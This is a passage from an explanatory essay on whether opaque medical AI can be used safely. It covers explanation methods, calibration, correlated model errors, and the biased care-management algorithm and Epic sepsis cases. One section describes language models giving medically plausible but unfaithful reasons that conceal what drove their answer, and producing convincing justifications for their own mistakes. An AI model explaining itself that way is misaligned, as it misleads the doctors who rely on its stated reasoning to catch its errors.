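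A difference in catch rates could have the same effect. The AI in the invented case had an error rate of 5% and did 120 units of harm. If people caught half of an interpretable model's errors, and these were just as severe, its error rate could be almost 8% before it did as much harm as the black box.

That assumes doctors would catch more of an interpretable model's errors, which is far from certain. Grote cites research by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggesting that people struggle to notice mistakes even in fairly simple interpretable models, because they have too much information to take in.

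Algorithm aversion and automation bias also need different remedies. Hatherley and colleagues worry that doctors will reject good advice, while in many of the experiments with planted errors, doctors accepted bad advice. An explanation that makes doctors trust an AI more, whether or not it is right, will reduce algorithm aversion but worsen automation bias. To reduce both, an explanation has to make them trust the AI more when it is right than when it is wrong.

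Hatherley and colleagues don't reject opaque AI, but they say it will often be uncertain in advance whether an opaque or an interpretable system is the better choice. In 2023, they could point to a lack of evidence that even the most accurate systems benefited patients. The MASAI trial has since provided some evidence of benefit, for an AI that was presumably opaque, like most imaging systems. This makes it harder to argue that doctors can't use opaque AI well, though it doesn't show that an interpretable system would have done worse.

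They also mention the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate. She thinks they can do about as well as neural networks when the data consist of meaningful facts, as many medical records do. The pneumonia results support her. This is harder to imagine for scans, where the raw data are millions of pixels. Grote doubts that logistic regression or a decision tree (a flow chart of questions) could replace the best neural networks for scans. He adds that a decision tree with enough branches also becomes hard to understand.

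Nonetheless, Grote prefers models built to be interpretable, including neural networks with some interpretable parts. One such model, by Barnett and colleagues, predicts whether a lump in a mammogram is cancerous by comparing the lump's edge with typical examples, which it learned with the help of radiologists' markings. It also highlights the areas it used. A radiologist can therefore object that the lump doesn't resemble the examples, which wouldn't be possible with an ordinary heat map.

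The radiologists in that study had an AUC of 0.91, and the model had one of about 0.84. Grote notes that nobody knows whether an unrestricted network would have done better, or whether radiologists make fewer mistakes with this model than with a heat map. He hopes that models built on medical knowledge will perform more consistently across hospitals, and he would accept some loss of accuracy for that. The benefit is unproven, but the trade could be a good one if it prevented a failure like the hip fracture network's at Stanford.

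### Whether doctors can judge an AI's reasons

A doctor can also use an AI's reasons to improve her own judgement. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, describe a doctor who plans one treatment while an AI recommends another. She sees that the AI's recommendation depends partly on the patient's ethnicity, investigates and learns of a genetic risk she had overlooked. With a different patient, she might find that the AI had wrongly linked a disease to ethnicity, and so reject its advice. If the AI were opaque, she could only follow or ignore its advice.

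Lim and colleagues call this critical engagement. They think it would help doctors keep their skills and make automation bias less likely. They cite studies in which explanations made people less likely to rely on automated advice when they shouldn't, though the results varied with the kind of explanation and the task. Their argument covers only interpretable models and post hoc explanations that closely match how the black box works. They leave open whether such explanations are possible for any black box worth using.

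Lim and colleagues also discuss an awkward example from Muralidharan and colleagues. An AI recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy for a patient called Hal, and the explanation shows that the AI gave a lot of weight to the fact that he likes badminton, which seems irrelevant. Lim and colleagues reply that badminton may stand for an active life, so Hal's doctor could use the explanation to start a conversation about what he values.

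This might help Hal, but it weakens the case for using explanations to catch errors. A doctor who can find a sensible meaning in badminton could probably also find one in a quirk of the data, and so miss that the AI is wrong. Babic and colleagues warn that people tend to turn explanations into misleading stories and then become overconfident.

Checking reasons also takes time, and Lim and colleagues accept that it may not be worthwhile in an emergency. Wabro (2024) goes further in *Could XAI harm patients in time-sensitive environments?* (XAI is short for explainable AI), which draws on interviews with software engineers who work on AI for heart disease. Wabro argues that an explanation may contain errors that a doctor has no time to detect, and that a well-designed black box may then be better for the patient than a poorly designed explainable system.

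### Experiments with explanations

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations keep a faulty AI from misleading doctors. According to The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, the participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. Participants saw an AI's predictions for six of the nine. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see image-based explanations with these predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

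Some predictions came from an ordinary AI and others from AI that the researchers had deliberately biased. With the ordinary AI and its explanations, participants' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher than without any AI. With the biased AI, it was 11.3 points lower, and the explanations did not prevent this drop.

This is good evidence against relying on image-based explanations to catch an AI's errors. It provides little evidence about interpretable models, which the experiment didn't test. The participants also had no real patients to examine, and a doctor at the bedside might have noticed something that contradicted the AI.

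Lim and colleagues think the explanations failed because the clinicians didn't understand AI well enough to use them. They suggest designing explanations with doctors' help and teaching doctors to read them. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour also said doctors need better explanation tools. Training may help, but planted errors still misled trained doctors in the Pakistani trial.

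Better explanations might also show doctors something more useful than a red patch on the image. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 118 people each saw one of three kinds of explanation. One kind, called counterfactual, showed how an image would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. People understood these explanations better than the other two kinds and trusted them more. But the participants weren't medical experts, and more trust helps only if the AI is right.

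The same review describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% after seeing an AI's prediction and 88.5% after also seeing a heat map. The last increase wasn't statistically significant, and it may have come from looking at the scans a third time. Most of the benefit came from the AI's prediction, which helps only when it is right.

An explanation can seem to work if researchers test it only on correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports improved accuracy, but all the AI's advice in the study was correct, so an explanation that persuaded people to agree with anything would have done just as well. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could have a different effect.

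Evidence of this kind is also often weak. The systematic review rated only about one in six of the studies it assessed as having a low risk of bias. One of those was a survey in which 97 clinicians said they found heat maps understandable and trustworthy. Jabbour and colleagues' results show why a hospital shouldn't treat such clinician ratings as evidence that doctors will catch more errors.

### Reasons written by language models

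A language model can explain its diagnosis in ordinary medical prose, which is much easier to read than a heat map. Suppose its explanation for diagnosing a pulled muscle is that the patient's chest hurts when pressed. The doctor can check that reason as she would a colleague's, whether or not the tenderness led the model to its diagnosis.

But if the muscle is tender and the woman also has a clot, this check won't reveal the mistake. The model may have chosen its diagnosis because another doctor had written "probably muscular" in her notes, and then given tenderness as the reason. A written reason is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Tenderness would be a medically reasonable explanation but an unfaithful one, and a doctor reading it wouldn't know that the model was repeating someone else's guess.

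Researchers can look for influences that an explanation leaves out by changing one detail at a time. If they delete the note "probably muscular" and the model now diagnoses a clot, the note affected its answer. If the original explanation didn't mention the note, it left out something important. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, every model gave worse advice after physicians changed details that shouldn't have mattered, which suggests that such hidden influences are a real concern. The benchmark didn't measure whether the models' written reasons mentioned those details.

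Lim and colleagues distinguish explanations, which show how an AI reached a decision, from justifications, which show why the decision is a good one. A second language model could write justifications for a black box's recommendations without knowing how the black box works. Lim and colleagues compare this to a doctor hiring a skilled speaker to defend all her decisions. Because the speaker could make a convincing case for almost anything, a convincing case is little evidence that the doctor is right.

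Lim and colleagues cite reasoning mistakes by GPT-4, which is now an old model. Newer models reason better, but the objection still applies because they may also produce more convincing arguments for their own mistakes, and doctors may then catch fewer of them. Lim and colleagues accept that a model would be valuable if it reasoned well and identified the black box's errors instead of justifying them. Its output would be closer to a second opinion than to an explanation.

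### Systems that report their uncertainty

An AI could also help doctors catch its errors by telling them when it is likely to be wrong, without giving reasons. Starke, Drogt and Jongsma propose in *Computer Says* that medical AI should show how uncertain its answers are, warn doctors when information is missing and make clear which questions it can't settle. For example, it could report a 60% chance of a clot instead of just a clot. These percentages are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 60% of patients given a 60% chance of a clot actually have one.

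An AI with calibrated confidence percentages can refer difficult cases to a doctor. Suppose it gets 50 of 1,000 scans wrong, and 40 of those errors are among the 200 scans where its confidence is lowest. If a doctor reads those 200 instead and gets 20 wrong, the total falls from 50 errors to 30, including the AI's 10 errors on the other 800 scans. The doctor also reads only a fifth of the scans, so she may read them more carefully.

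The 10 remaining errors are a problem because the AI reported high confidence in its answers and no doctor reviewed those cases. Perfect calibration wouldn't remove such errors. An AI that is right in exactly 99% of the cases where it reports 99% confidence is still wrong about 100 of every 10,000 such patients, and nothing in its output distinguishes those 100 from the other 9,900.

Calibration can also fail when conditions change. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner and the AI still makes 50 errors, but 30 of them are now among the 800 scans it is confident about. If the doctor again gets 20 of the other 200 wrong, the total is 50, the same as if the AI had read all 1,000 scans alone.

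The hip fracture network's scores shifted so far at Stanford that some broken hips must have scored close to zero. A doctor who read those scores as probabilities of fracture would have taken them to mean that the bones were almost certainly intact.

Strange errors may be especially hard to catch using confidence scores. The network that mistook the altered panda for a gibbon did so with 99% confidence, so a rule that sent uncertain images to a person would have missed it. A high confidence score may also lead a doctor to accept a wrong answer she would otherwise have questioned.

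A warning can also come from models other than the one that made the diagnosis. Their ratings, like those behind the traffic light that helped doctors question ChatGPT, might flag a mistake that the first model made with high confidence, unless the other models confidently make the same mistake.

Starke and colleagues recognise that an overly cautious AI can also mislead doctors. An AI that reports doubt about every patient will rarely be confidently wrong, but it doesn't help doctors decide which patients to examine again. Doctors will probably learn to ignore its warnings, including the few that matter.

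## The same error repeated across many patients

A doctor who tends to mistake clots in the lung for pulled muscles endangers her own patients, but her colleagues may not make the same mistake. If a widely used program makes it whenever a patient has an old scar on the lung, it endangers such patients in every hospital that uses it. In a bioethics paper that HealthExec quotes, Robin Pierce, Sigrid Sterckx and Wim Van Biesen write that each physician's mistakes have a limited effect, while one algorithm can lead all its users to the same wrong interpretation.

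Errors are correlated when they tend to occur in the same cases. Correlation changes which patients get a wrong diagnosis and how easily someone can correct it, without adding to the total number of errors.

### The same total, differently spread

Suppose 1,000 doctors each see 100 patients with chest pain in a year and misdiagnose 2% of them, independently of one another. Suppose also that an AI sees the same 100,000 patients and misdiagnoses all 2,000 who have a scarred lung, but no one else. The doctors are no more likely to misdiagnose patients with a scarred lung than other patients.

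| | 1,000 doctors | One AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses in a year | about 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Risk to a patient with a scarred lung | 2% | 100% |
| Risk to any other patient | 2% | 0% |
| Errors a second doctor would put right | about 1,960 | about 1,960 |
| Errors the AI would put right if asked for a second opinion | about 1,960 | 0 |

The average patient faces the same 2% risk of error from the doctors as from the AI, and if each error does equal harm, the total harm is also the same. But a scarred patient could visit ten hospitals that use the AI and get the same wrong answer at each. To discover the error, she would need to ask a doctor or use a different kind of program, and ten matching answers would give her little reason to do so.

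The AI's yearly total of errors is also harder to predict. The doctors' independent errors largely even out, so together they will almost always make between 1,870 and 2,130. A hospital that buys an AI doesn't know what flaws it has. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a flaw makes it misdiagnose 20,000 of the 100,000 patients and a 90% chance that it makes no errors at all. The expected number of errors is still 2,000, but the actual number will be zero or 20,000. Someone who cares only about the average should be indifferent between this AI and the doctors. But the variation may matter too, for instance if 20,000 patients who all need urgent treatment would overwhelm the hospitals.

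Real doctors don't err independently. They learn from similar textbooks and follow the same guidelines, and most of them misdiagnose certain diseases. So the contrast with AI is less sharp than in the table.

### A program that mistook spending for illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so the health systems use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such algorithm, which affected millions of people. *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of SCAN Health Plan slides on the research, puts the number at 70 million patients a year.

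The program used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict the cost of the patient's care the following year. Health systems treated a high predicted cost as a sign of serious illness. At the hospital in the study, patients whose scores were in the top 3% qualified for enrolment automatically. Doctors received a prompt to consider enrolling the rest of the top 45%.

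Companies usually keep such software secret, so outsiders can see that something is wrong without finding out why. Obermeyer and colleagues, however, obtained the program's inputs and scores for nearly 50,000 patients from 2013 to 2015, along with records of the patients' later health. They found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8.

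They found that the program predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so testing it on the task it was trained for would have revealed no problem. But Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because poverty and distrust kept some of them from getting care. An accurate prediction of cost therefore made them look healthier than they were. If equally sick patients had received equal scores, Black patients' share of those who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

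Doctors could have corrected some of this when deciding whom to enrol, but they corrected very little. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking the sickest of them would have made it 26.9%.

The flaw was present in 2013, the first year of the data, but the public didn't learn of it until the study appeared about six years later, in October 2019. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million patients and got the same result. It worked with the researchers to try a version that predicted a mix of health and cost instead of cost alone, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. They hoped to include a better version in a future release.

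New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group, the company behind the program, to show that the program was not racially discriminatory or stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reported that UnitedHealth defended the product.

This case shows that a program can score well on its own test while making the same kind of mistake about a very large number of people, with doctors doing little to correct it. The program didn't diagnose anyone, though, and its complexity wasn't the problem, since a simple checklist that predicted cost would have had the same flaw.

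### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells software that many American hospitals use to keep patient records. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems and released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) independently tested Epic's sepsis model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. They took the scores the model had given patients at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019 and checked which of those patients developed sepsis. They calculated an AUC of only 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. Their paper appeared in June 2021, about three years after the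 model's release.

Epic disputed the study. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis using billing codes, a definition he thought was of little clinical use. The model also took into account whether a patient was on antibiotics. Doctors often prescribe these because they already suspect an infection, so some of the model's warnings may have given them no new information. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later analysis of 77,000 patients, in which the model looked accurate when researchers included predictions it made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis.

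The arrival of Covid-19 affected the same model at many hospitals at once. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the model's alerts jumped at 24 hospitals in four health systems, even though the hospitals had fewer patients.

But the model did worse in some places than in others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Staff at a hospital where it worked well could easily have assumed it worked well elsewhere.

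Epic released a second version in 2022, with a newer definition of sepsis and an option to adjust the model to each hospital's patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It performed better than the first version at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. But most of its alarms were still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

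Epic's sepsis model isn't a clear example of an accurate but opaque diagnostician either, because its first version wasn't accurate. Evan Hackstadt, a computer science student, argues in *Beyond Explainability* (2026) that the model's black-box nature hid its circular reasoning. That may be true, but the first version was a logistic regression, the readable kind of model that the pneumonia researchers had chosen as the safer option. Epic's secrecy hid its reasoning. The second version combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to understand, and it performs better. But Epic also changed the definition of sepsis and let hospitals adjust the model, so we can't attribute the improvement to the extra complexity alone.

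### Whether one AI can check another

A hospital could try to protect itself by having a second company's AI review the first one's diagnoses, but this works well only if the two AIs make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would choose the same one a third of the time if they picked at random. They did so about 60% of the time. In a larger set of 349 models answering questions that mostly had ten options, models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. But accurate models tended to share mistakes even across companies, so mistakes may become more alike as models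 improve.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. When 15 models voted on each question, the majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

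These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't mean that a second model would overlook 60% or 87% of the first one's errors. Suppose two AIs each misdiagnose 50 of the same 1,000 patients, and 25 patients are misdiagnosed by both. If the AIs give the same wrong diagnosis to 60% of those 25, they will agree on a wrong answer for 15 patients. A doctor who reviewed every disagreement would look at 60 cases and have a chance to correct 35 of the first AI's 50 errors. At 87%, the doctor would have a chance to correct about 28.

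That is still a useful check. If the AIs' errors were independent, though, both would be wrong about only two or three patients, so the doctor could correct almost all of the first AI's mistakes. The 15 patients for whom the AIs agree on a wrong answer may also be worse off than with one AI, because a doctor has more reason to believe two programs that agree.

The language models' agreement may partly reflect the questions, since some wrong options are tempting and people might choose them too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by comparing two models' agreement against how often other models give matching wrong answers to the same question. This helps identify unusually similar pairs of models, but it doesn't show whether two models are more alike than two doctors.

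In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies forecast the outcomes of 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 would mean that their errors were unrelated and 1 that they always erred together. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. If diagnosis is similar, a second AI is a much poorer substitute for a second doctor than its accuracy suggests. But none of these studies tested diagnosis, and GPT-4o, one of the three models, is now old.

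Shared errors also make it harder to use one AI to measure another's error rate. Kim and colleagues found that a model marking other models' answers scored weaker models too highly, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. A hospital that used a second AI to audit its diagnostic AI could therefore underestimate how often the diagnostic AI was wrong.

### Why a shared flaw may be easier to fix

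Repeating the same error across many patients is dangerous, but the repetition can also make the error easier to find. In the chest-pain example, each doctor makes about two errors a year with no obvious connection between them, while the AI's errors all involve scarred lungs. A hospital that checked the true diagnoses of 5,000 of its patients would find about 100 such errors by the AI. The manufacturer could then correct the program for everyone, whereas improving the doctors would mean retraining 1,000 people, who might forget what they were taught.

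Over time, being able to fix the AI could matter more than the harm it does at first. If the doctors never improve, they will make 20,000 errors in ten years. If the manufacturer fixes the AI after six years, about as long as it took for the care-management flaw to become public, the AI will have made 12,000. A fix after one year would reduce that to 2,000. Even an AI that began with a much higher error rate than the doctors could make fewer errors over the decade if it were fixed early enough.

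The care-management case supports this argument. The program's bias came from an older pattern in American medicine, in which Black patients got less care than equally sick White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues write that researchers had recognised this for at least two decades. Some of the causes lay with doctors, including how they perceived Black patients' pain, and the pattern persisted even though it was known. Once the bias was in a program, Obermeyer's team could measure it precisely and trace it to a single choice about what to predict. By changing that choice, they removed most of the bias on the manufacturer's own data, a correction nobody can make to a hundred thousand doctors.

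But hospitals don't always install a correction when it becomes available. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 125 health care organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model in May 2025, almost four years after the Michigan study and two and a half years after the second version came out. At that time, 78 were using the second version. In August, more than 100 were still using the first. A company that runs a language model on its own servers could replace it for every user in a day, although a bad update would reach everyone just as fast.

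The flaw also has to leave a pattern that someone can see. Hospitals record race and lung scars, so an analyst can sort patients by them, but they don't record the kind of smooth curve that may have caused the hip fracture network to err. Even if one such feature caused all of the AI's mistakes, a list of them could look as random as a list of the doctors' mistakes.

### The monitoring this depends on

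To find a shared flaw, somebody has to keep the AI's answer for each patient, including those it cleared, and later find out what was wrong with them. If the flaw is rare, hospitals also have to pool their records. Suppose an AI misdiagnoses everyone with a feature that one patient in 5,000 has. A hospital with 20,000 patients a year will see four of these errors, which could easily be mistaken for chance. Across 500 such hospitals there will be 2,000. Finally, someone must be able to get the manufacturer to fix the program and the hospitals to install the new version.

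Some of this has been done. Before deciding whether to use Epic's second version, the Boston health system Mass General Brigham ran it for more than five months in 2024 without showing doctors the results. The model scored every adult patient in hospital every 15 minutes. Dutta and colleagues checked its performance on 198,494 visits, separately by sex, race and type of hospital, and found no decline from week to week. The argument for correction depends on records like this, but this one covers only one large academic health system over a few months.

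Wong and colleagues wrote in 2026 that health systems commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without testing them on their own patients. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) argues that medical AI needs more thorough evaluation in use than the usual monitoring of products after they go on sale. Regulation in the United States may instead be loosening. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration exempted some software that advises doctors, according to Hackstadt.

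Even a careful hospital has trouble monitoring a program its doctors are using. If an alarm leads a doctor to order antibiotics and tests, the patient is more likely to meet the definition of sepsis that researchers use to check the alarm, so the program can look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues write that the way doctors change their behaviour after a program is introduced is a recognised problem with no standard solution. Their study had some protection against this problem, because all four health systems had already been using the first version and sepsis rates stayed about the same after they switched versions.

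The definition of sepsis used to evaluate the program also counted only patients who eventually got antibiotics and had a sample tested for infection. If the program and the doctors both missed a case of sepsis and nobody treated it, the patient counted as a success for the program. Monitoring chatbots that people use at home is even harder, because the company has the conversation and the hospital has the diagnosis, if the patient ever goes to one.

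## Whether testing can show that an opaque system is safe

Monitoring finds an AI's flaws only after they have harmed some patients. A hospital would rather find them beforehand, and it has to rely on tests if nobody can understand how the AI works. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, uses the name Validation View for the idea that doctors are justified in using a black box's output once the black box has passed the kind of testing that drugs and medical devices go through. On the rival Explanation View, doctors also need to know why the black box produced that output.

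### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London has made a well-known argument for relying on tests. In a passage that Sparrow and Hatherley quote, he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that they have used lithium to stabilise moods for half a century but still aren't certain why it works. Doctors had good reason to use both drugs because patients improved. By the same reasoning, they can use an AI that nobody understands if it has done well in tests.

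London also thinks that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons treating breast cancer long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible because they thought this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer. Researchers tested this by giving beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, to people at high risk of lung cancer. They had to stop the trial early because the people taking it were developing lung cancer and dying at higher rates than the control group.

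Suppose a black box misses 10 of 100 patients with cancer, and an interpretable model misses 20. If the misses are equally harmful and people catch them equally often, choosing the interpretable model so that doctors can follow its reasoning leaves more patients with undetected cancer. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". Hatherley and colleagues say that a preference for accurate black boxes may be a lethal prejudice too, since patients benefit only if doctors interpret the output well.

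Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recommends using interpretable models instead of opaque ones. This would answer London's argument wherever interpretable models are just as accurate. Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, doubts that they can keep up with opaque models. People build interpretable models largely from what they already understand about a disease, and Mishra doesn't expect that understanding to grow as fast as data and computing power.

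London doesn't accept that the asthma rule counts against opaque models. In his view, the mistake would have been to use the pneumonia models to decide who needed care. He thinks an interpretable model could even encourage this mistake, because a doctor who can read a pattern may take it for a cause. He would restrict each system to the decisions it has been tested for, much as regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses.

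*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) objects to the comparison with drugs, pointing out that medicine already requires more understanding for some tools than for others, and that only specialists may operate X-ray machines. But Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, note that doctors are responsible for how they use MRI scanners, which they often can't fully explain either. The user of a scanner most needs to know when its pictures are likely to mislead, and tests can reveal a good deal about when an AI is likely to mislead too.

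A bigger problem with the comparison is that drugs are tested differently. A drug company has to show what happens to patients who take the drug, including any side effects. The Boston and Microsoft studies instead measured how often an AI named the right disease in existing records. The comparison with drugs therefore supports using an opaque AI that has improved patients' health in trials, but not one that has only beaten doctors at naming diseases. London himself wants trials that compare AI with usual care and measure outcomes that matter to patients, so he doesn't claim that accuracy on old cases is enough.

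### Trusting a result and acting on it

Durán and Jongsma explain how a doctor could be justified in believing an AI she doesn't understand. Suppose a program calculates chemotherapy doses. On their theory, called computational reliabilism, she may believe that a dose is right because the program gets most doses right.

Durán and Jongsma take four kinds of evidence for reliability from earlier work on computer simulations. Developers can check the program against known solutions and experimental data, test whether its results depend on some quirk of the model, and look at its past successes and failures. The fourth kind is expert judgement, which Durán and Jongsma consider especially important in medicine.

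Durán and Jongsma don't think explanations can replace this evidence. If a second program explains the first, the doctor needs a reason to trust the second, which may be just as opaque. That is a fair criticism of some heat maps, but not of a short equation, which anyone can read. They are also inconsistent about transparency, saying that their theory doesn't require it but later calling it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

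A system can be right most of the time and still be unsafe. Suppose the dosing program gets 99 of every 100 doses right, but the one it gets wrong is ten times too high. A pharmacist gets only 95 right, but the other five are slightly too low and do little harm. Under computational reliabilism, we would be justified in believing either of them, and the program is right more often, but most patients would be safer with the pharmacist.

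Durán and Jongsma distinguish believing a result from being justified in acting on it, so they would not tell the doctor simply to follow the program. In their example, an AI reliably detects that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to prevent an infection, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected. Both put safety first and accept the AI's result, so its reliability can't show which of them is right.

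Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but "still see reasons for fear". Durán and Jongsma, in *Response to our reviewers*, say their critics' most prominent shared worry was about the merits of computational reliabilism, particularly as an alternative to transparency. For safety, the theory's main gap is that it leaves out how severe errors are. A hospital could fill this gap by checking how much harm the program's mistakes do as well as how often it makes them.

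Holm accepts that validation may sometimes be enough for a doctor to rely on an AI. He thinks it is not enough when doctor and patient decide together, because the patient may need to know why the AI recommends one treatment over another. This objection would apply even if the AI were perfectly safe.

### Hinton's surgeon

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, argued for opaque AI in a tweet that imagined a choice between a human surgeon who cures 80% of patients and an AI surgeon that cures 90% but can't explain how it works. Most people would presumably choose the AI.

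Hinton's example is persuasive because its figures are cure rates. If the AI surgeon makes a terrible mistake, the patient isn't cured and the cure rate falls, even if nobody notices the mistake, so the figures include much of what an error rate leaves out.

An older version of the choice counts diagnoses instead. *The AI doctor will see you now*, a study of news coverage, quotes a 2012 *Guardian* article in which David Levy, an expert on chess programs, asked whether people would rather have a human doctor who is right 80% of the time or a computer that is right 95% of the time. In 100 patients, the doctor would make 20 errors and the computer 5. If the computer's errors did more than four times as much harm on average, patients would be worse off with the computer. This reversal can't happen in Hinton's question, at least if being cured is all that matters.

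Some failed operations do more harm than others, though, so the cure rate isn't quite all that matters. If each of the human surgeon's 20 failures shortens a patient's life by 10 years and each of the AI's 10 failures shortens one by 25, the AI's patients lose 250 years of life in total and the human surgeon's lose 200.

Another difficulty, according to *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*, is that treatments work differently in different patients. The paper calls the choice easy if the AI fails only on the most severe 10% of cases and the human surgeon would fail on all of those too, because nobody loses by choosing the AI. But the AI could also cure all 20 patients the human surgeon can't and fail on 10 whom the surgeon would have cured.

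A patient who doesn't know which group she belongs to should still choose the AI, because it gives her a 90% chance of a cure instead of 80%. But if the ten patients the AI fails on all have some recognisable feature, such as an earlier operation, they should go to the human surgeon. The hospital would then cure all 100. It can do this without understanding the AI, but it has to record which patients each surgeon cured, because an overall cure rate doesn't show that.

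University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* quotes Hinton as hoping that doctors will gain "an intuitive understanding" of how AI works. A doctor can understand in general how neural networks learn without knowing why a network made a particular diagnosis.

### The charge of a double standard

People who want explainable AI may be asking for something doctors can't provide either. A radiologist may see at a glance that a shadow is cancer but struggle to say what convinced her. Any reasons she does give may be ones she thought of afterwards. London compares a doctor's judgement to a neural network in her head that other people can't inspect.

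Durán and Jongsma describe a paper that makes this objection. In it, Zerilli and colleagues reject the assumption that medical AI must be more transparent than human decision-makers, and deny that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions.

One reply is that people know what kinds of mistakes humans usually make, which is why Roger's hippopotamus is so disturbing. A hospital knows that a tired doctor is more likely to overlook something and that a junior doctor may not recognise a rare disease, so it can arrange for somebody to check their work. It may not know when an AI's work needs checking. This gives hospitals a reason to treat doctors and AI differently, even if neither can explain a diagnosis.

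But the reply can be overstated. Knowing that doctors often miss strokes hasn't solved the problem. Researchers can also learn what kinds of errors an AI makes. The audit of the hip fracture network used only 400 X-rays, but it suggested that the network did badly on bones distorted by other diseases.

An individual doctor is much harder to test than an AI. Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients with chest pain a year and misdiagnoses 2% of them. Telling reliably whether her true error rate was 2% or 3% would require finding out what was really wrong with about 1,700 patients, which is 17 years of her work. Developers can run an AI on 1,700 old cases in a day or so. Hospitals therefore trust individual doctors on much weaker statistical evidence than they could demand for an AI.

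Doctors make similar mistakes, so research on doctors in general applies to some extent to each one. Research on one neural network may apply little to another, and a network's flaws can reach far more patients than one doctor's. These are good reasons to test an AI more thoroughly than a doctor, but not to require explanations of its output.

### What an outcome trial counts

Defenders of opaque AI often argue that it is more accurate than doctors, while critics reply that its mistakes may be worse or harder to notice. Both could be right, because accuracy doesn't measure how much harm each mistake does. To settle whether the AI does more harm overall, researchers can randomly assign patients to care with or without it and count how many die or become seriously ill.

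Such a trial counts a severe error as more serious than a trivial one because it harms the patient more. It also counts errors nobody noticed. If an AI misses a clot and the patient dies at home, her death goes into the results even if no one connects it with the AI. In the invented case, a large enough outcome trial would favour the doctor, even though an accuracy test would favour the AI.

Holm quotes three defenders of testing, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, who want AI to be rigorously validated in many different populations. They would require evidence that patients' health improves and that marginalised groups don't suffer disproportionately. An AI that had only beaten doctors on old scans would not meet their standard.

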